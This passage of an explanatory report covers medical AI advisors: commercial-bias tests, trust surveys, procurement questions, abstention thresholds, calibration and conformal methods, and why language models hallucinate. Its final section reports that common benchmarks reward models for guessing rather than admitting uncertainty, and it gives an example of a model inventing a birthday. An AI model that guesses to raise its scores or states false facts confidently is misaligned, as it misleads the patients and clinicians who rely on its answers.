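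Buyers can test for commercial bias directly. Suppose independent specialists choose treatments for 500 cases and pick the sponsor's drug 60 times, while the advisor picks it 110 times. The advisor added the drug in 60 cases where the specialists chose something else and left it out in 10 where they chose it. This alone does not prove influence, because the advisor may simply overuse common drugs. But if it adds an equally common rival drug only 12 times and leaves it out 11 times, the manufacturer should have to explain the difference.

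### How people judge machines and their makers

Most people cannot run such a test, so they judge benevolence from what they know of machines and companies. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2024) reports a survey of 400 delivery riders in mainland China and three experiments with 2,350 participants in total, all on AI systems that manage workers. Participants saw AI management as less benevolent than human management. An earlier poster, *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022), reported that this perception reduced trust even after controlling for perceived ability and integrity. People trusted algorithmic managers less than human ones in supportive workplaces, but distrusted both equally in abusive ones.

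A manager has power over a worker that an advisor does not have over a doctor, so these findings may only partly apply to advisors. HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient do workers trust them* (2025), the Hong Kong university's account of its own research, describes further studies with more than 1,500 US employees, in which trust in AI management depended on how much empathy a situation demanded. A patient who has just learned that she has cancer may want benevolence from an advisor more than a pharmacist checking a dose does.

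Friendlier language does not seem to make machines look more benevolent. *Understanding affective trust in AI* found that describing ten applications as "augmented intelligence" that "collaborates with" people, instead of as "artificial intelligence", changed neither perceived benevolence nor affective trust, the emotional side of trust. Perceived benevolence was still positively associated with affective trust in 21 of 24 tests, after accounting for familiarity and cognitive trust.

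For *Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in Health* (2024), Martens, De Wolf and De Marez surveyed 1,082 people in Flanders in June 2020. They asked about IBM Watson Oncology, which suggests cancer treatments to hospital specialists, and ADA Health, a smartphone chatbot that suggests diagnoses to the public. Respondents rated their trust in the data, developers and company behind each system on a 100-point scale. The average was 62.1 for Watson and 54.7 for ADA.

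Martens and colleagues combined benevolence and integrity into one measure, perceived fairness, and found that it predicted trust about as well as perceived accuracy did. The standardised coefficients were 0.50 for fairness and 0.40 for accuracy with Watson, and 0.44 and 0.46 with ADA. Perceived control was a weaker predictor, at 0.09 for Watson and 0.20 for ADA. Some of the link between fairness and trust was almost inevitable, because one fairness question asked whether the company was fair and one trust question asked whether people trusted the company. Fairness and accuracy ratings for Watson correlated at 0.77, which suggests that many respondents had one overall impression and barely distinguished between a skilled system and a well-meaning one.

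Only 30 respondents knew of the company behind ADA, so nearly everyone else based their ratings on a short description. Watson's higher score also does not show that it deserved more trust. Two years before the survey, the health news site STAT had reported on internal IBM documents describing unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson.

A Norwegian survey found a much larger gap, this time between kinds of organisation. In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) asked 129 patients and 64 staff in clinical neurophysiology, the specialty that tests nerves and brain activity, whom they trusted to store and use health data securely, lawfully and ethically for training AI.

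| Organisation | Patients who trust it | Staff who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Public healthcare providers | 86% | 78% |
| Universities and research | 72% | 71% |
| Private healthcare providers | 23% | 31% |
| Industry or commercial suppliers | 11% | 8% |

These figures concern the handling of data, and someone who distrusts a company with her records may still think its advice is good. Only 11 percent of the invited patients replied, and Norwegians have unusually high trust in public institutions. Even so, private healthcare providers scored far below public ones, so the low figure for industry probably reflects suspicion of commercial motives more than suspicion of AI. About half of each group also said they would trust a system more if it came from Norway or from elsewhere in Europe, compared with 9 percent for the rest of the world.

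Patients may never form a view of the manufacturer. In interviews reported in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients who had been satisfied with their earlier care seemed to extend their trust in health professionals to the technologies those professionals used. This puts a heavy responsibility on the hospital, because patients who trust it may also trust a product from a company they may never have heard of.

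### What a buyer can ask for

A hospital can get evidence that its patients cannot. Each request in the table below concerns what a manufacturer has done or will sign, because any manufacturer can claim good intentions.

| Subject | What to request | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | All income connected with the product, including advertising, sponsorship and the use of patient data | The names of sponsors are confidential |
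| Published failures | Known errors, withdrawn versions and tests with poor results | There are only success stories |
| Response to incidents | A dated record of one real incident, from the first report to the correction | Customers heard about the fault from the press |
| Liability terms | The clauses on who pays when bad advice harms a patient | The doctor carries the whole risk |
| Abstention threshold | Who set it, on what evidence, and who can change it | Nobody knows, or the sales department set it |

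A manufacturer that publishes twelve known faults may look worse than a competitor that publishes none, but the competitor may not have looked for any. How a manufacturer handled a particular incident is more informative than the number of faults it lists. One of Singh and Mayer's questions about benevolence is whether problems with an AI system are corrected once someone discovers them. A buyer can ask how many days the manufacturer took to warn its other customers, and call one of them to check.

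Liability terms are informative because they affect the manufacturer's money. A company that pays part of the damages when its advice harms someone has a financial reason to avoid harm, whatever its motives. If the sales brochure compares the advisor to a specialist but the contract calls it a reference tool and makes the doctor fully responsible, the contract is the better guide to how far the company trusts its product.

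A funding disclosure at purchase is not enough, because the manufacturer can find a sponsor later. The contract can require the manufacturer to report any payment from a firm whose products the advisor might recommend, and let the hospital end the contract if the manufacturer receives one. A short first contract also helps. If Mayer and colleagues are right that people learn about benevolence later than about integrity, the hospital will know much more about the manufacturer's benevolence after a year of updates, complaints and invoices than after the sales presentation.

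The hospital should answer some of these questions itself, because its managers may have changed the threshold or the alerts. Doctors have as much reason to know about a target for shorter stays as about a drug company's sponsorship.

### How far the law can replace goodwill

Ryan's sexist employer behaves well because he fears the law, so his staff can rely on him as long as the law is in force. A buyer might accept a manufacturer that behaves well for the same reason. But violations have to be detected, which can take years. When Practice Fusion made its deals, federal law already prohibited kickbacks for recommending drugs paid for by public health programmes, yet sponsored alerts reached doctors for about five years. The law also covers only the conduct it defines, so a ban on kickbacks doesn't stop a manufacturer from training its advisor to predict cost instead of illness.

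The European Union's AI Act takes a more preventive approach. Its rules for "high-risk" systems require manufacturers to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and state how accurate the system is. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the act itself, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would normally include medical devices.

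The act will give buyers better information about an advisor's purpose and limits, but it doesn't oblige a manufacturer to put the patient's good before its own profit when two options are both medically acceptable. Liability law comes closer to changing the manufacturer's incentive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and prevents manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to people injured by a defective product. A hospital that buys an advisor before the act's high-risk duties apply can write the main ones into its contract, along with a requirement to disclose sponsors.

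## Setting the rule: when should the system abstain?

The right abstention threshold depends on how the doctor's time used by an abstention compares with the harm a wrong suggestion can do to a patient. A buyer who asks how a manufacturer chose its threshold should be told how it weighed the two. C. K. Chow published the basic rule for doing this in 1970, and much of the later work refines that rule or tries to estimate the probabilities it needs.

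### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 10 and an abstention costs 1. The unit could be money or minutes, since only the ratio matters. If the advisor is right with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. Abstaining costs 1 whatever *p* is. Answering is therefore cheaper when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which happens when *p* is above 0.9. The same steps with other costs give the general rule:

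answer only if *p* > 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error)

If the penalty for an error were only 4, the threshold would fall to 0.75. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so an advisor should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability falls on. An advisor loses nothing by confusing 0.93 with 0.99, since both are above the threshold, but it will make serious mistakes if it can't tell 0.85 from 0.95. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

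The expected loss from abstaining also depends on how often the doctor who takes over the case is wrong. If her time counts as a loss of 1, an error counts as 10, and she gets 20 percent of such cases wrong, abstaining has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and the threshold falls to 0.7. With a specialist who gets only 5 percent wrong, the expected loss is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.85. The same software should then abstain more often where a specialist is on call than in a clinic where a junior doctor works alone at night. But this sends the least reliable suggestions to the doctors least able to question them, so a hospital might reasonably depart from the rule.

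### When one error is worse than the other

Missing a disease often does more harm than a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary test. Suppose a missed disease does 20 units of harm, a false alarm does 2 and an abstention does 1, and let *q* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Saying "no disease" does 20 × *q* units of harm on average, which is less than 1 when *q* is below 0.05. Saying "disease" does 2 × (1 − *q*) units on average, which is less than 1 when *q* is above 0.5. Abstaining does the least harm on average when *q* is between 0.05 and 0.5.

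| Probability of disease | Cost of "no disease" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.96 | 1 | "No disease" |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.30 | 6 | 1.4 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.60 | 12 | 0.8 | 1 | "Disease" |

The advisor abstains on the second patient even though it gives her a 90 percent chance of being healthy, and answers on the fourth although it gives him only a 60 percent chance of being ill. A product with a single confidence threshold for both answers can't do this. With a threshold of 0.9, it would call a patient with an 8 percent chance of disease healthy, at an average loss of 1.6, and abstain on one with an 80 percent chance, where answering "disease" would carry an average loss of only 0.4. When the two kinds of error differ this much in the harm they do, a buyer should ask for a separate threshold for each answer.

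The costs are judgements that differ between hospitals. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) lets each site state its own costs and then pick from settings the developers have already calibrated, but warns that this choice adds no statistical guarantee. Clinicians who can't agree on one figure can try several. If they set the cost of a missed disease at 50 instead of 20, the lower threshold moves from 0.05 to 0.02. The hospital can then count how many of last year's patients fall between those two values, and if there are only a handful, the disagreement hardly matters.

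### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe how a threshold performs on a set of test cases:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

The two figures are informative only together. An advisor that answers ten easy cases out of 1,000 may have a selective risk of zero and still be useless. If an advisor answers nothing, its selective risk can't be calculated, and *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, leaves it undefined instead of recording a zero.

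Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are clear and 200 are ambiguous. The advisor gets 95 percent of the clear cases right and 60 percent of the ambiguous ones. If it answers them all, it makes 40 errors on the clear cases and 80 on the ambiguous ones, so its selective risk is 12 percent. If it abstains on the ambiguous cases, its coverage falls to 80 percent and its selective risk falls to 5 percent.

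The doctors now have to decide the other 200 cases. Assuming they follow the advisor whenever it answers, abstaining reduces the total number of errors only if they get more than 60 percent of those 200 right. At 75 percent, they make 50 errors and the total falls from 120 to 90. But at five minutes each, the 200 cases take 1,000 minutes, or about 33 minutes of a doctor's time for each error avoided. If the doctors got only 65 percent right, they would spend 100 minutes for each error avoided.

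Further abstentions bring diminishing returns. The first 200 remove 40 errors from the advisor's answers for every 100 cases declined. If the advisor can't tell the clear cases apart, declining another 100 removes only five errors and takes more than eight hours. This pattern also goes back to Chow. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates his finding that the slope of the trade-off between errors and abstentions equals the tolerated probability of error. At a threshold of 0.9, declining ten more borderline cases removes one error on average.

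The example also shows how well the advisor ranks cases by their risk of error. It is 88 percent accurate overall. If its ranking were perfect, the 200 cases it declined would have included all 120 errors, and every remaining answer would have been right. If it had declined 200 cases at random, 12 percent of the remaining answers would still have been wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from a perfect ranking the selective classification gap. They attribute it to inherently ambiguous cases, limits of the model, poor ranking, small samples and other factors, including changes in the data.

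### Coverage in recent breast screening studies

The largest recent tests come from breast screening. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues ran an AI system on 41,469 past examinations. They chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The system's predictions were certain for about 38 percent of the examinations, and it would have decided those alone rather than just advising. Two radiologists read the rest.

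The combined procedure recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 when two radiologists read every case. The AI was better at separating cancers from healthy cases when it was certain, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). It was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts.

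*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea in routine practice, following 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI labelled 56.7 percent of the examinations normal and would have raised an alarm on another 1.5 percent if the radiologist had found nothing. It left the remaining 42 percent or so unlabelled. Radiologists still read every image and could overrule the label. They found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations labelled normal, about 1 in 5,800, not counting any cancers that they also missed.

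Among examinations whose reading time the study could measure, the median was 16 seconds with a normal label and 30 seconds with no label. The unlabelled images were probably harder to read anyway, but even if abstention caused the whole difference, 200 abstentions would add about 47 minutes instead of 17 hours. A hospital should measure the added time for its own task before it sets a threshold.

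### Where the confidence score comes from

A system can be uncertain about a case because the case is ambiguous or because it is an outlier. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) illustrates the distinction with a system that classifies tumours from measurements of their cells. A tumour is ambiguous if its measurements lie close to the line that separates benign from malignant tumours, and it is an outlier if nothing like it appears in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction but uses the term "novelty" for the second kind.

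An ordinary probability score is much better at flagging ambiguous cases than unfamiliar ones. A very unusual tumour may lie far from everything in the training data and also far from the dividing line between classes, so the advisor reports high confidence without evidence to support it. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate uncertainty and what they assume about future patients.

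| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Cases with known answers from the hospital's own kind of patient | The patients or the equipment change |
| Cautious calibration | The same cases, and staff time for extra abstentions | The change is larger than the safety margin |
| Ensemble of models | Several trained models and the computing power to run them | All the models make the same mistake |
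| Conformal prediction | Test cases that are interchangeable with future ones | New patients differ from the test cases |
| Learning to defer | Doctors' own decisions on many cases, plus the correct answers | The doctors or their performance change |

#### Calibrated probabilities

Modern systems tend to be overconfident. Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* describes clinical language models that often reported almost no uncertainty before researchers at Washington University retrained them so that their stated uncertainty matched their errors. A simpler remedy is to correct the model's confidence scores without retraining it. The manufacturer compares stated confidence with results on cases that were not used in training. If suggestions with a stated confidence of 95 percent were right 88 percent of the time, the advisor should report 88 percent instead.

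The usual summary of calibration can hide serious faults in tests for rare diseases. It groups cases by stated probability, measures the gap between stated and actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an advisor gives 950 patients a 2 percent chance of disease, which is correct, and 50 patients an 80 percent chance when only half of them are ill. The average gap is 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.015, which looks excellent even though the advisor overstates the risk for those 50 patients by 30 percentage points.

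Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, identify this problem and propose giving small groups more weight. Their setting would raise the figure in this example only to about 0.02, so a buyer should also ask for each group's results separately.

Rabanser and Papernot explain that most recalibration methods change the confidence scores but keep their order. If every 0.95 becomes 0.88 and every 0.90 becomes 0.80, an advisor that declines the 200 least certain cases will decline the same 200 as before. Recalibration makes a threshold of 0.9 mean what Chow's rule assumes, but it rarely helps the advisor tell its good answers from its bad ones, so a developer who wants to improve that needs a different score.

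#### Cautious calibration

Even a well-calibrated advisor's confidence figures are right only on average, so some are too high and others too low. Figures that are too high are the greater risk because the hospital may bear the full loss from an error, whereas figures that are too low lead at worst to an unnecessary abstention, with a loss of 1. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024) therefore propose probabilities that deliberately lean towards underconfidence in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*.

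Reporting confidence on the low side makes most sense when an error is very harmful. If an error carries a loss of 1,000 and abstaining a loss of 1, Chow's threshold is 0.999. An advisor that reports 0.9995 when its true probability of being correct is 0.99 will answer, and its expected loss will be 10, ten times the loss from abstaining. The disadvantage of low reports is that they no longer match actual frequencies, so doctors who see them should know that they tend to be too low.

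#### Ensembles

An ensemble is several models trained separately for the same task. If the models disagree about a case, the advisor abstains. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five models to decide which thyroid nodules needed a needle biopsy. The advisor abstained if the models disagreed too much or if the probability of cancer fell between two thresholds.

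The disagreement score was a poor choice. Averaged over all levels of coverage, selective risk was 4.5 percent when cases were ranked by disagreement and 3.1 percent when they were ranked by the ensemble's highest probability. Ranking by a single model's highest probability gave 3.2 percent, almost as good as using all five models. If a manufacturer advertises an ensemble, a buyer should therefore ask how much better the ensemble is than one model with a plain probability score.

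#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the true one in, say, 90 percent of cases. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) describes the usual version, which divides past cases into one group for training the model and another for setting the threshold.

Suppose the second group has 99 cases. For each, the developer computes a score that rises as the model's probability for the true diagnosis falls, then sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the 90th of these. If the new patient is like the other 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 90. The advisor answers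 if the list has exactly one diagnosis and abstains otherwise.

The condition that the new patient is like the others is called exchangeability: nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones except that it came later. The method works with any model and makes no other assumption, which explains its appeal. (Researchers in this field call the share of lists that contain the truth "coverage". To avoid confusion with the share of cases answered, it is called the hit rate here.)

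An advisor with a 90 percent hit rate can be wrong in more than 10 percent of the cases where it gives a single answer. Suppose a test has two possible diagnoses, and the advisor lists both for 500 of 1,000 patients and only one for the other 500. Lists with both diagnoses can't be wrong, so all 100 misses fall among the 500 patients who got a single answer, and selective risk is 20 percent. A buyer who wants a limit on selective risk should ask for a method that guarantees that limit directly. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) mentions conformal methods that do.

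The guarantee is also an average over all patients, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that it does not extend to subgroups. A system could reach 90 percent overall by scoring 93 percent on 900 patients with a common skin type and 63 percent on 100 with a rare one. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group if they have enough cases. Lists may also be too long. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists with several experts' opinions and found that the lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. An advisor that abstains whenever a list has more than one entry would therefore decline cases it could have answered.

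#### Learning to defer

The methods described so far use only the advisor's own uncertainty. Learning to defer also uses an estimate of how likely the doctor is to be right. Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to an error and 0.5 to using a doctor's time. In one case, the advisor has a 70 percent chance of being right and the doctor 60 percent. The expected loss is 3 if the advisor answers and 4.5 if the doctor decides, so the advisor should answer. In another case, the chances are 92 percent for the advisor and 99 percent for the doctor. The expected loss is 0.8 if the advisor answers and 0.6 if the doctor decides, so the advisor should abstain. With a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, the advisor would wrongly abstain in the first case and wrongly answer in the second.

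To achieve this precision, the hospital needs to know what its doctors decided without help on many cases, including cases where they were wrong. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) observes that researchers had proved guarantees for a recent two-stage form of the method but had not demonstrated them on real medical images read by human experts. It tests such a system and adds the option of sending a case to a doctor along with guidance from the AI.

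The estimates of doctors' skill can also go out of date as staff leave, trainees improve and people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) address these problems. A hospital with a small, changing team will probably do better with a well-calibrated threshold.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar patients

All of these methods learn from past cases, and their most dangerous failure is to keep assigning high confidence when new patients differ from the old ones. The table shows results from three recent studies in which researchers applied a system to data from elsewhere without adjusting it. The kidney figures come from *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) and the skin figures from *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion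 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*.

| Task | Measure | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | Hit rate of conformal lists (target 90%) | 97% | 22% |
| Skin lesions | Hit rate of conformal lists (target 90%) | 90% | 84% |
| Skin lesions | Cases answered | 32% | 12% |
| Skin lesions | Accuracy on cases answered | 98% | 93% |
| Thyroid nodules | Cases left to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
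| Thyroid nodules | Biopsy recommendations that were for cancer | 95% | 62% |

The skin and thyroid systems reacted to the unfamiliar data by abstaining more, as a cautious system should. This protected patients only in part. None of the cancers in the new thyroid data got a suggestion to skip the biopsy, but more than a third of the biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules. (Cancer was also less common in the new data, which accounts for part of that fall.)

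The kidney system is more worrying because one of its models gave a single answer for every new patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A hospital would not have noticed this by watching the abstention rate. The same signal worked better in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, a study of systems that detect attacks on computer networks. The abstention rate jumped in all twelve trials when the data changed, and measuring it did not require knowing the correct answers. A jump in abstentions is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate does not prove that the system is working well.

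Statistical tests that compare new data with old are not enough either. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used non-clinical data from around the COVID-19 pandemic, such tests detected a change on every task but could not distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. Hit rates that had been close to 90 percent in validation later ranged from 12 to 100 percent.

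Abstention sometimes works well under these conditions. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* tested a lymphoma classifier on 789 outside samples that differed measurably from the original data. The plain model got 129 wrong, and the conformal version flagged 112 of these for an expert. Since nobody can tell in advance whether abstention will work this well, a hospital has to check some of the advisor's confident answers against the truth. If selective risk is at its intended level of 5 percent, a random sample of 200 of these answers will contain about 10 errors. If the risk has doubled, the sample will contain about 20, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

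### Scores that do not rank errors

An advisor may also abstain on the wrong cases. Sorting past cases by confidence and calculating the error rate at several levels of coverage will show whether it does. If the confidence score is good, the error rate on the remaining cases falls steadily as the advisor declines more. If the rate hardly changes, the score contains little information about errors, and abstaining only creates work. In the example with 120 errors, an advisor with a useless score would decline 200 cases containing about 24 errors instead of 80, and the doctors would still spend 17 hours on them.

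The chosen threshold may also depend heavily on chance. Sadib and colleagues set their thresholds five times, each time on a different part of the same data. The probability of cancer below which the advisor would suggest no biopsy ranged from 1 percent to 38 percent, and the share of cases left to a radiologist ranged from 23 to 39 percent. A buyer should ask how much the threshold varies when the manufacturer repeats the procedure, because a threshold given to three decimal places can still be very uncertain.

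### A threshold tuned on old data

A threshold can stop working even when the score still ranks patients correctly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography system in the background at two London screening services in 2023, using a threshold based on images from 2016 to decide which women the AI would recall for tests. The AI would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human readers. An abstention threshold can go wrong in the same way.

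The system's AUC was 0.98 on both old and new images, so it still ranked women by risk as well as before, and only the cut-off was wrong. The researchers noticed after about two weeks and reset it, which brought the AI's recall rates down to 6.7 and 10 percent. Because the AI's results did not affect any patient's care, the mistake did no harm. A hospital can likewise run a new advisor silently for a few weeks and compare the rate of each answer, including abstentions, with what the manufacturer predicted.

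A change in how common a disease is can make a threshold unsuitable, even when the images look the same. Suppose an advisor learned from data in which 70 percent of nodules were cancerous, and it gives a nodule a 50 percent chance of cancer. In a clinic where only 5 percent are cancerous, the same image implies a chance of about 2 percent. With the penalties used earlier, the advisor's answer for that nodule would change from borderline "disease" to a clear "no disease". Sadib and colleagues calculated that the share of nodules recommended for biopsy that are cancerous would fall from 95 percent in the first setting to 29 percent in the second. A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can correct for this before the first case.

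### More abstentions than staff can handle

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, but abstentions do more harm once doctors run out of time to review them. Suppose a department has 1,000 cases a week and 20 spare hours. At five minutes each, it can review 240 abstentions, more than the 200 it expects. If new equipment doubles abstentions to 400, about as sharp an increase as in the thyroid study, reviewing them takes 33 hours. After four weeks, 640 cases are waiting.

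The department could respond by lowering the threshold until the team can handle the number of abstentions. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.8 implies that an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, rather than a tenth. That may be true for an overworked team, but the clinicians responsible should make the choice knowingly, and they should first find out why the abstentions doubled. If the advisor is abstaining because it no longer recognises the images, lowering the threshold would suppress the warning without fixing the fault.

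Even when total reading time falls, a service can also run short of particular staff. Kelly and colleagues simulated a screening service in which the AI replaced the second reader. Total reading time fell by 32 percent, but readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60 percent, from 7,740 to 12,408. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not settle disagreements, so the AI would reduce one group's workload and increase another's.

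If capacity is fixed, the department should reserve it for the abstentions that reduce expected loss the most. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) treats this as a learning problem, but the losses already suggest a simple rule. Suppose the loss is 20 for a missed disease, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for an abstention. When the probability of disease is about 9 percent, either answer has an expected loss of 1.8, so abstaining saves 0.8. At 40 percent, answering "disease" has an expected loss of 1.2, so abstaining saves only 0.2. The saving shrinks much faster below 9 percent than above it, falling to 0.2 at 6 percent but only to 0.5 at 25 percent. A department that can handle half of its abstentions should therefore rank them by the saving, keep the top half and let the advisor give the answer with the lower expected loss on the rest.

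## Getting a language model to say that it does not know

The abstention thresholds described so far all need a confidence score, and a language model does not automatically give one. It writes a diagnosis in the same fluent sentences whether or not its training text contained the relevant facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

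### Why guessing pays

Both main stages of training contribute to the problem. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can still produce a plausible date when the text didn't include a particular person's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors. Suppose someone uses the model's own probabilities to sort statements into true and false, when half are true and half are false. When the model writes freely, its rate of false statements will be at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting. For facts without a pattern, the limit depends on how often they appear in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A similar medical fact might be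 a dose for a rare condition that only one article mentions.

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, so the proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable. The proof applies to models that imitate their training text well, which is the aim of pretraining. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to be accurate and helpful, and they could also teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage them from doing so.

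Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It can answer 70 correctly and can only guess at the other 30. If it abstains on those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it gets about 7.5 of them right on average, which raises its score to 77.5 but also produces 22.5 wrong answers. Guessing can't lower its score, however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

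This argument from incentives shows that a developer who trains a model for high test scores will reward guessing, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in today's products comes from such training. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and attributing guessing to the whole field's tests is convenient for a company that chooses its own training methods. Still, a company that trained its model to abstain would fall in the rankings its customers read, and few companies would choose that.

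### A scoring rule that makes errors expensive

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are scored. Each question would include a confidence target *t*, and the instructions would explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 0.9, an error loses 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 points.

If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

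*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when this figure is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns the condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* > *t*. The table shows the average score for answering at several levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
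|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 9, the model that guessed on 30 questions would score about −125 instead of 77.5, while the version that abstained would still score 70. This is Chow's rule in exam form. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 10 points less.

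Some school exams and earlier hallucination tests already deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence target and that mainstream tests should adopt it. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to trade accuracy against errors without knowing how much an error counts, and no single model can be best for every penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust to all of them.

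A buyer can use the same idea to test a product by asking it the same questions with targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and recording coverage and selective risk each time. Coverage should fall as the target rises, and at least about nine in ten of the answers given at a target of 0.9 should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. If coverage is the same at all three targets, the instruction is having no effect.

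The rule has limits that matter in medicine. It penalises every error equally, so recommending a slightly high dose of paracetamol counts the same as recommending a fatal dose of chemotherapy. It also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, although a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or respond with a question. Connecting the model to a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

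### Five ways to obtain an abstention

Without waiting for better tests, a manufacturer can ask the model how confident it is and withhold answers below a threshold. This method takes the least computation because it adds only a few words to each reply, and research cited by Kalai and colleagues found that such self-assessments help predict whether an answer is right. But the model generates the stated percentage just as it generates the rest of its text, so the manufacturer has to compare it with actual results and correct it, as with any other confidence score.

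Language models also assign a probability to each possible next word, which can indicate how certain a model is without a separate question about its confidence. This works for a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, but in free text the probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer. A model that gives 45 percent to "heart attack" and 40 percent to "myocardial infarction", which are the same diagnosis, might appear much less certain than it is.

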